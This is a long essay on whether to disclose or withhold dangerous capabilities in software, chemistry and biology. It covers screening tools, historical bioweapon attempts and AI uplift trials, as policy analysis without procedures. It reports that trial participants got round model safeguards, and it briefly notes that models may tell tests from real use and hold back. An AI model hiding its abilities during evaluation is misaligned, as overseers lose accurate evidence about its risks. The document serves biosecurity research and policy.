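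In April 2026 Anthropic applied a similar idea to a whole AI model. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, so Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it first to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Within about a month they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Lawfare reports that OpenAI has also given qualifying defenders special access to a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

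Finding flaws has proved easier than repairing them. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg (2026) maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he writes that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the repair is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the year's count of published flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, and that outages at several large organisations suggest rushed patches are breaking systems.

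AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while someone repairs it. jefftk's blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that two people reported nine hours apart. Someone else noticed the repair in the public code, worked out what it was for, and announced the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument that agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. jefftk concludes that secrecy periods should be very short and keep getting shorter.

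The case for disclosing software flaws still holds. If attackers can find a flaw within hours, they would probably have it without publication, so publishing it adds less danger. And, as Schneier observes, once defenders have patched a flaw, they have denied it to attackers forever.

Nuclear design is at the opposite extreme from software. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists in the 1960s had published methods of enriching uranium. This would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own, because centrifuge designs are no use for building bunkers. Civil defence planners need to know how large an explosion would be and how dangerous the fallout is, but they can learn this without learning how to make a bomb.

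The knowledge needed for defence overlaps more with the knowledge needed for attack in biology than in nuclear weapons. Health officials can plan for a fast-spreading disease without knowing how to make one, but vaccine designers often need a pathogen's genetic sequence, which may be exactly what an attacker lacks. Biology also has no equivalent of enriched uranium, whose scarcity stops most people who understand the physics from building a bomb. Publishing biological details can therefore help defenders more than publishing nuclear ones, but protection may also depend more on secrecy.

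### Toxic chemicals and the experiment of 2022

The best-known chemical case began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the resulting paper by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two specialists in dual-use research. The company had spent decades trying to improve health with computers, and Urbina and colleagues admit that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

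The researchers made a program that normally designs drugs and avoids toxic molecules look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it rated as more toxic than the known ones. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the team used open data and a 2015 Mac.

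The team did not make or test any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore takes the experiment as evidence of how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not of how toxic the new molecules are. The known weapons among the results suggest that the program was generating the right kind of molecule, but they don't show that the unfamiliar ones would work or that anyone could make them.

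The authors left details of their approach out of the published paper but showed them to the reviewers. The editor and reviewers then cut more. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says that people had emailed to ask for the molecules and that the company would never share them. The journal also published the paper by accident before telling the authors, who learned of it from blogs and so lost control over how the news reached the public.

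In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed, made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An attacker can choose a known chemical weapon, and a new one would pose the same problems of obtaining ingredients, making the substance and using it. New molecules might matter more to a state that wanted to avoid detection or existing controls, but a state could probably repeat the experiment by itself.

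Withholding details protects less when the data and software are public. Even removing the data may not be enough, because Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, found that leaving out the sensitive part of a dataset did not stop a model from extrapolating to it. Deliberately adding errors to that part worked better. Their test on real molecules used solubility in fat as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, so the method might not work as well on nerve agents.

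Defenders gained mostly awareness from the 2022 paper, and no new antidote. Ekins heard from the White House, the FBI and other government bodies, and spoke at a workshop on AI in chemistry connected with the international chemical weapons treaty. The added danger was probably small too, since the paper left out the molecules and most of the method. It still got officials' attention, which suggests that researchers can often alert officials without publishing such details. Ekins still asks in his slides whether the paper should have been published at all.

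### Why pathogens rarely have a patch

For a pathogen, the hardest condition to meet is having a defence in time. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, jefftk (2023), who moved from software engineering to biosecurity, praises the openness of computer security but thinks it would be bad practice in biology. No vendor is responsible for the human body. A fix for one threat can take years, a general fix may be impossible, and living with the threat in the meantime could be extremely expensive.

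jefftk asks readers to imagine that computer security had never developed. Driverless cars and robot surgeons run on old, insecure software, and the only protection is that people with the skill to attack them have better things to do. Publishing every flaw would be disastrous in such a world, even though it has worked well in the real one. Real programmers learned to defend themselves through decades of computer worms and break-ins. Societies can't prepare for engineered pandemics by suffering a few hundred small ones first.

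In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange lists several other advantages for the attacker. Making one vial of a dangerous agent costs far less than making billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, whereas defenders have to prepare for all of them. The one advantage Moulange credits to defenders is that they have much more money and can mostly work in the open. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, that also found that biology favours the attacker.

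Publication may help attackers more slowly in biology than in software, which favours the defence. An AI agent can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, but a biological attacker still has to do laboratory work, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out. However, SecureBio thinks governments could misjudge when defenders need a warning, because there is no clear point at which an AI model becomes dangerous.

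SecureBio regards Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos as a success, but one that depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly. Early access would also be less useful to defenders in biology. A software company that gets a model two months early can use it to repair its own code. A health ministry given the same two months might update its plans and order supplies, but it couldn't vaccinate a population against a threat that nobody has identified yet.

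Whether disclosure strengthens defence can depend on the pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast viruses such as HIV, for which there is still no vaccine, with cases where scientists could develop an effective treatment fairly quickly. In those cases, publication might help more than it harms.

The value of disclosure also depends on its timing. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine against it that December. Because the virus was already spreading, publication gave vaccine designers what they needed and gave attackers very little. If someone had published the genome of an unknown pandemic virus before any outbreak, attackers could have started work on the same day as the vaccine designers. This difference is a good reason for Bloomfield and colleagues to lift their data restrictions during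 a serious outbreak. It also makes the success of open data against COVID-19 weak evidence about whether to publish dangerous sequences in advance.

### Screening software can be patched

Part of biological defence does run on computers. DNA synthesis companies can update their screening software without waiting for a clinical trial, as they did after Microsoft's private warning.

In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe an attempt to make such warnings routine. The SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024, maintains a shared definition of which sequences are cause for concern. Its members have dealt with several possible weaknesses, including the one Microsoft found, under data-sharing agreements based on ordinary computer-security practice. They are now setting up a permanent group to connect the people who test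 the tools with those who maintain them.

The comparison with software is imperfect. Alexanian and colleagues note that the most-studied weaknesses in screening tools tend to affect many tools at once, because they usually come from a change in biological understanding or a fault in public data. Different companies' tools may therefore miss the same thing, but a single well-directed warning can improve the whole field if every maintainer hears it before an attacker does.

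Updating screening software also has no effect at a company that doesn't screen. NTI has estimated that about one in five DNA orders probably goes unscreened. If updated software caught 97% of dangerous orders, roughly the rate at which the Paraphrase fix recognised the designs most likely to work, and attackers chose a company at random, screening would stop about 78% of dangerous orders. An attacker who looked for a company that doesn't screen could avoid nearly all of that protection, even if disclosure were responsible for all of it. Improving the software therefore does the most good if more companies use it.

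*Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) attributes the gap partly to the cost of screening tools and the difficulty of fitting them into commercial practice. It also mentions benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. NTI adds that as DNA gets cheaper, the fixed cost of screening is a greater burden on companies that screen voluntarily.

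### Open code or an encrypted list

The designers of screening tools disagree about how much of the defence should be visible. IBBIS, the nonprofit that guards the Paraphrase data, offers the Common Mechanism, which Wheeler et al. present as a shared minimum for companies around the world. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it as free and open-source. A small company in a country without its own biosecurity experts can install the program, read the code and adapt it, and outside researchers can look for mistakes. The company can also run it on its own computers, so it need not send customers' orders to anyone else.

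SecureDNA hides the list of hazards instead. Its designers worry that anyone who learned exactly what the system looks for could evade it, and that companies won't send confidential orders to an outsider. The system therefore scrambles both the customer's sequence and the hazard list, using a mathematical operation that is easy to perform but very hard to reverse. It then compares the scrambled versions, and a match means the order contains a hazard. This keeps the rest of the order hidden from the operator and the rest of the list hidden from the customer.

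SecureDNA can explain how the encryption works and still keep the list secret, so this is not security by obscurity in the usual sense. The list could include hazards that would be dangerous to name in public. New entries could also reach every user at once, without each company having to install an update.

Encrypting the list prevents outsiders from checking it for omissions or for harmless sequences that don't belong there. The system also relies on exact matches, so its designers have to predict variants of each hazard and add them to the list. AI could redesign a hazard in a way they didn't predict. Open tools that look for broader similarity might catch it, though the Paraphrase Project found that they can miss such designs too.

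Attackers can practise on an open tool. By Peter Swire's test, secrecy does little for a defence that attackers can probe freely, and anyone can probe a program on their own computer. Probing a hosted service is riskier because the operator can investigate odd patterns of use and limit how often people use it.

The two approaches suit different cases. A company that doesn't screen would reduce risk by adopting the open tool, even if a skilled attacker could study it. An encrypted list seems better for a newly discovered hazard that few people know about. A company could use both, and vetted experts could check the encrypted entries in confidence.

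### Defences that need no details

Some biosecurity specialists would rather avoid choosing between secrecy and disclosure by building defences that work against almost any pathogen. Ventilation, air filters and good masks can remove airborne germs whatever their genetic sequence. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by engineers who work on vaccines and public health, describes mSCAPE, a British programme that detects and tracks emerging pathogens by analysing genetic material in samples. Scientists don't have to know in advance which pathogen they are looking for.

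*Perspective*, a 2025 workshop paper on lessons for biological AI, notes that security engineers used to concentrate on keeping intruders out, but now often assume that someone will get in and keep checking everyone. The paper recommends that biosecurity rely less on fixed lists of known threats. On this view, the most useful thing to borrow from software is its resilience, which doesn't depend on publishing every flaw.

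Vaccines fit the argument less well than clean air does. A factory that can switch quickly between vaccines is useful against many diseases, and a vaccine against a whole family of viruses might work against a member that nobody has seen. But a vaccine for a new pathogen usually requires specific information about it. Without that information, scientists can still build the factory and practise on harmless or familiar viruses, then get the pathogen's genetic sequence once an outbreak begins.

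If the argument is right, it weakens the case for publishing dangerous details. An engineer designing an air filter gains nothing from learning which mutation makes a virus spread faster. In the worked example, publishing such details would increase m and hardly change f. Defenders do need some general information, such as how quickly AI models are improving at biology, to persuade governments to pay for filters and surveillance. A developer can provide this by publishing a model's test scores without publishing the model's answers.

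Broad defences would also make mistakes about disclosure less harmful. If they reduced the expected loss in the example from 100 to 40, publishing the details that had raised the loss from 100 to 120 would now raise it from 40 to 48. Publication would still do more harm than good, but the harm would be smaller, so a society with good defences could be more relaxed about borderline papers.

Most of these defences are not yet in place on that scale. Air filters have to be installed one building at a time, so they are more like Blaze's locks than a software update. Surveillance only gives a warning, and someone still has to respond. A Gavi publication also describes unequal preparation between countries as one of the biggest weaknesses in global biosecurity. A country with clean indoor air and fast laboratories might reasonably accept more openness than one without them, but people in both countries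 can read a paper published in the first, and the disease it describes can spread to both.

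## How much do published knowledge and AI tools help an attacker?

The worked example of patches and countermeasures used an invented figure for how much disclosure helps attackers, and nobody has measured the real one. Some evidence about its size comes from groups that tried to make biological weapons using published information, and some comes from trials that compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet.

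### The al-Qaeda memo

People often cite a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, as evidence that public warnings gave terrorists the idea of using biological weapons. Late in 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers that turned out to have come from al-Qaeda (ArtsJournal, 2004). Their files included the message, which was dated 15 April 1999 and addressed to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif.

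Cullison quoted the message in *The Atlantic* in 2004, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the passage in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy. Al-Zawahiri did write the famous line about these weapons, that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

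In the rest of the message, which gets less attention, al-Zawahiri reported on a book he had mostly read. It had led him to articles in *Science* and two medical journals and to several more books, and he hoped Atif could find someone to obtain them. But he did not expect reading to be enough, and wrote that looking for a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

Warnings alone probably did not start al-Qaeda's interest, either. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. The article also suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax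 could kill half of Washington. A photograph of him doing this allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. The memo is good evidence that warnings steered one leader towards biology, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored it.

Al-Zawahiri and Atif began their programme a month after the message, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They used a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who by his own account visited a high-security laboratory in Europe but could not obtain a harmful strain of anthrax. He complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and had served in the Malaysian army's medical corps. The American invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar. Sufaat later asked a contact at an Indonesian institute to help restart the work, but the contact refused.

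Al-Qaeda found relevant papers in the open literature, but it never got a harmful strain or a specialist who could work with one. The war in Afghanistan cut the programme short, so it is unclear whether a few more years would have been enough.

### Skills that papers leave out

Aum Shinrikyo had the money and scientists that al-Qaeda lacked, but it still failed with anthrax. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the cult acquired only a harmless strain used in vaccines. When members released it from the top of a Tokyo building in 1993, the preparation was too poor to spread well. More reading might have told them they had the wrong strain, but it would probably have helped less with the preparation, which depends more on practice.

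Pita and Gunaratna write that even the American and Soviet weapons programmes, which employed impressive teams from many fields, ran into problems that ended some lines of research. The US General Accounting Office wrote in 2002 that producing anthrax spores is "not an exact science", since batches vary even in a highly sophisticated facility. Small cells without links to one another are much less likely to have the tacit knowledge this work requires, and Pita and Gunaratna found that jihadist manuals on the internet hardly covered biological agents.

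An attacker who already has the skill needs neither published research nor AI tools. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the American government, was solely responsible. His job gave him access to highly secure laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around checks on identity and authorisation, and safeguards inside an AI model do little to stop them.

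In a review of this history in CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen points out that terrorists mostly prefer easy, reliable methods. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as Ivins did. Islamic State's chemical weapons were crude, even though the group at one point ruled more people than live in New York City.

Bergen nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers. Terrorist groups often recruit graduates, particularly engineers, and some have started to use AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for anything biological. They had learned to use chatbots partly from members of Islamic State, who came to train them in person.

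### The sceptical view in 2024

History can't show how much AI helps an attacker, and for a long time experiments couldn't either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Hooker and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack, and whether biological AI models could help them design something new. The paper describes the existing studies as early-stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. It concludes that the AI systems available at the time did not pose an immediate risk, and calls for more rigorous work on future ones.

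This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. In one of the few controlled trials, RAND had randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. It found no significant difference in the plans' viability. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAND's result applied to chatbots as they stood in the summer of 2023. Earlier trials in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer.

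Researchers have since partly answered the complaint about methods by running larger trials with proper comparison groups. The conclusion about risk is harder to update because the two most informative trials, both published in early 2026, tested AI models from about the same time and produced results that seem to conflict.

### Large gains on a computer, small ones in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, describes a study of work done entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research group Active Site put novices in a working laboratory.

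| | The computer study | The laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices, of whom 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison | AI and the internet, or the internet alone | The same, assigned at random |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Tasks | Eight sets of written, multiple-choice and programming problems | Five laboratory tasks based on the way scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence |
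| AI models | Included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from midway, Claude Opus 4 | Included o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end |
| Main result | People with AI were 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9) | 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the three core tasks |

The gain in the computer study is too large to be due to chance. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

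It is less clear what the study measured. AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a participant who copied the model's answer would often have done better. A high score therefore shows that a novice could obtain a good answer, but not necessarily that the novice understood it or could have used it.

Active Site's participants had to use the answers in a fully equipped laboratory, where they were trying to make a harmless virus. They had safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI models had no safety classifiers, so refusals by these filters can't explain the result.

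Because so few people finished, the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

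Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did this task about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they chose afterwards and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

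### Why the two results differ

The choice of AI models explains little of the difference in results, since the two studies used many of the same models. The main difference is that a correct answer was enough to complete the task in the computer study, while people in the laboratory study still had to do the lab work after getting one.

Errors also mattered more in the laboratory. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for a DNA assembly task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, and their requests were correct about as often. Novices have little to check the models' answers against, so they can miss mistakes that an expert might have spotted.

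Some of what the participants needed to know was easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Small gains are also hard to detect when a job has several stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of success at each of three tasks and must complete them all. About 6% of novices would finish. If AI raised the chance at each task to 45%, about 9% would finish. In a group of 77, that is about seven people instead of five. The improvement would be real, but nobody could distinguish it from luck in a trial of that size.

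One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks such trials could understate or overstate AI's effect outside them. Participants may need longer to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells. Participants also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, and AI might help in ways the trial could not measure.

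The result still surprised people who study the subject. In a survey that accompanied the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The METR author says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they thought most of the risk also depended on other things, such as whether anyone with the skill wanted to cause an outbreak.

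### Other trials of planning and writing

The other recent trials mostly test what people can write down. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for people without scientific expertise who wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a workable version were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. Odds can make an effect sound larger than probabilities do. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have, which would still be a large effect. The Institute tried out some AI-written procedures in a laboratory to check its scoring.

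Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked 527 participants to plan a whole attack, from obtaining materials through to release, for a fictional attacker with a limited budget. The scenarios covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 139 participants working on biology. One group planned with a pre-release AI model and another with only the internet. A third group planned without AI on one day and revised the plan with AI on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

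AI did not materially improve the biological plans, which showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. Only the radiological plans met the team's full definition of material uplift, and Amazon added safeguards for that area and retested the model. But the definition was strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans, so a smaller or less consistent benefit would not have counted. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, AI-assisted biological plans had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The experts were judging plans on paper, but a real chance of that size would be worrying if many people attempted attacks.

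The British and Amazon results don't necessarily conflict. Writing one laboratory procedure is a well-defined scientific task, while an attack plan also involves money, suppliers and avoiding the police. AI may help a good deal with the procedure but much less with the whole plan. The two teams also used different models and scoring systems, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures across written tests and laboratory work. It recommends measuring uplift separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

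A smaller trial shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection asked 20 novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using each model. Seventeen scored zero, including nine of the ten who used Beam. Because every participant had an AI model, the trial measures Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add beyond Kimi K3, and can't show whether either model is more useful than a search engine. Reflection acknowledges that the trial is too small for statistical significance and says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

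Researchers have also tested what information models will give, without testing whether people can act on it. CTC Sentinel describes a study in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen produced information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the researchers considered real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a novice could carry out such advice.

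The trials undermine the sceptical view of 2024 on written biology, where chatbots now clearly help novices, which the earlier evidence had not shown. They support that view on physical work, where nobody has yet published a trial of comparable size showing a large gain. But the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and it would be rash to assume that newer ones are no better at helping a novice at the bench.

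The trials provide less evidence about experts, and hardly any about biological AI models. The Stanford team announced in August 2026 that it had made 16 AI-designed viruses, which might one day be used to kill harmful bacteria. Their work shows what capable scientists can do with such a model, but measuring uplift would require comparing them with a similar team that lacked it. The METR author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the goal is something new.

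### Whether an announcement helps by itself

A developer that announces a dangerous capability reveals much less than one that publishes a method or releases a model. The announcement can still be an attention hazard, and al-Zawahiri's message is the best evidence that this happens. The warnings that caught his attention made biological weapons sound simple, which gave al-Qaeda a reason to try to make them but did not make it more able to succeed. His recruits found that the work was harder than the warnings had suggested.

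Researchers who measure uplift have had to decide whether publishing their results is an acceptable risk. Hong and colleagues consulted a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the dangers of publication and approved it. The UK AI Security Institute argues that governments, companies and the public need clear evidence about where AI is heading, and it publishes scores but withholds the details of its riskiest tests. The researchers in the computer study feared that staying silent would leave governments unprepared. The METR author argues that a trial's methods must also be public, because policymakers could otherwise misread the result.

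These reasons are more persuasive for general findings than for specific ones. In June 2026, according to CTC Sentinel, the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures. After such a prominent warning, an attacker would learn almost nothing from another statement that AI is good at biology. An attacker would learn more from the name of the model that helps most, or the stage at which novices gain most from it, and these details might add little to what the public needs to know.

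A disappointing result could even discourage people. One of the anonymous experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours expected any honest account of the obstacles to do so. The laboratory trial is such an account, since about 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Cohen's broadcast with the bag of sugar instead made an attack look easy. If it did influence al-Qaeda, developers should be at least as careful about exaggerating a danger as about revealing it.

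No equivalent of the al-Qaeda memo is publicly known for AI. Anthropic has disclosed suspicious uses of its models, but it can't tell what first gave those users the idea.

### Why the evidence is so thin

To settle the question, researchers would have to give some people AI, ask them to make a real biological weapon, and see how many succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids this, and national laws restrict who can handle the most dangerous pathogens. Casadevall saw a similar obstacle to testing the Paraphrase Project's redesigned toxins.

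Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes or stop at a written plan. Gupta and colleagues accept that work on weapons cannot avoid this artificiality. A trial with a substitute can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. A dangerous virus may be harder to make than the harmless one in the laboratory trial, and would certainly be harder to handle safely. But an attacker might settle for a cruder result than the trial required.

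Trials are also slow. The METR author reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and that developers launched four new leading models while it was running. He or she suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This would work for a model whose developer can tighten the safeguards later, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

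Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability. A trial with human participants avoids some of this difficulty because it measures what people achieve with the model's help, but a model that held back would still distort the result.

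Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. The Combating Terrorism Center article relies partly on interviews with members of the intelligence service that arrested and questioned al-Qaeda's microbiologist. An official American commission concluded in 2005 that the group's biological programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated. People without access to classified reports are poorly placed to correct such misjudgements.

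The UK AI Security Institute says its own laboratory studies show that novices with AI can succeed at difficult tasks, and that those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. The difference might come from the tasks, the models or the people, but the Institute hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to tell. Secrecy about capabilities therefore hides some of the evidence people need to decide how much secrecy is justified. The Institute hopes to release more of this work, and it could publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the success rates without naming any hazardous tasks.

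## Can withheld capabilities stay withheld?

Withholding information or a capability from an attacker works only as long as the attacker can't get it elsewhere. The attacker might find it in public papers, or wait a few months for another developer to release a free model that provides it.

### How much is already public

Nobody has a full inventory of the hazardous biology that anyone can read online. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) began one with bioRxiv, a large biology preprint server. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from official lists of dangerous agents and techniques. The search matched 2,361, or 4.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, most of them taken from US rules on dual-use research. Of these papers, 232 averaged 3 or more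 on at least one criterion and were flagged.

If the other matches were similar, the model would flag about 550 preprints from the two years, or roughly 1% of the total. This estimate is uncertain because human experts have not checked the flags on any large scale. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers three times, its consistency fell below the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria. It could still tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, since it gave near-zero scores to 500 random preprints that the keyword search had not matched.

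A flag means only that an abstract discusses a sensitive subject in some detail. Someone who wanted to repeat the work would need the methods section far more than the abstract, and would still need the bench skills that most novices in Active Site's laboratory trial lacked. But when a journal withholds one worrying paper, readers already have hundreds of related ones. Withholding it makes a difference if it contains something the others lack, and counting abstracts can't show whether it does.

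Many biological AI models are easy to obtain. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI found that 58% came with public code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, or 1.4% excluding the leading general chatbots. AI software extracted most of these details from the papers, but Epoch AI's staff checked every reported safeguard by hand.

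The low figure for weights is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these models are small and fairly easy to rebuild where the code and data are public. About one in five was adapted from an existing model.

Epoch AI removed the details of safeguards from the public version of its database and offers them on request to people with a legitimate interest. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also withheld information from their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates tools by how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can get them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools were included in the final assessment. A public ranking of the most dangerous tools would draw the attention of people who might misuse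 them, but without the names, a university can't check whether its own software is on the list.

### Leaving hazardous data out of a model

Developers who want to release large biological models safely have mostly relied on data filtering, which means removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. The resulting gap in what the model learned remains in every downloaded copy, whereas users can avoid a classifier by running the model without it. Filtering also doesn't require the developer to vet users.

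The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, took this approach with Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of the training data, then released the weights, the code and that data. Evo 2 is one of the few specialised models for which Epoch AI found both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous abilities before release. The makers of ESM3 were more cautious and released only a smaller, filtered version.

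Both decisions depended on the filter still working after the weights were released. Wei, Che and colleagues considered its effectiveness unclear in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025). Retraining Evo 2 on the missing viruses had improved it, but nobody knew how much of the lost capability this restored, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

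### What it costs to undo a filter

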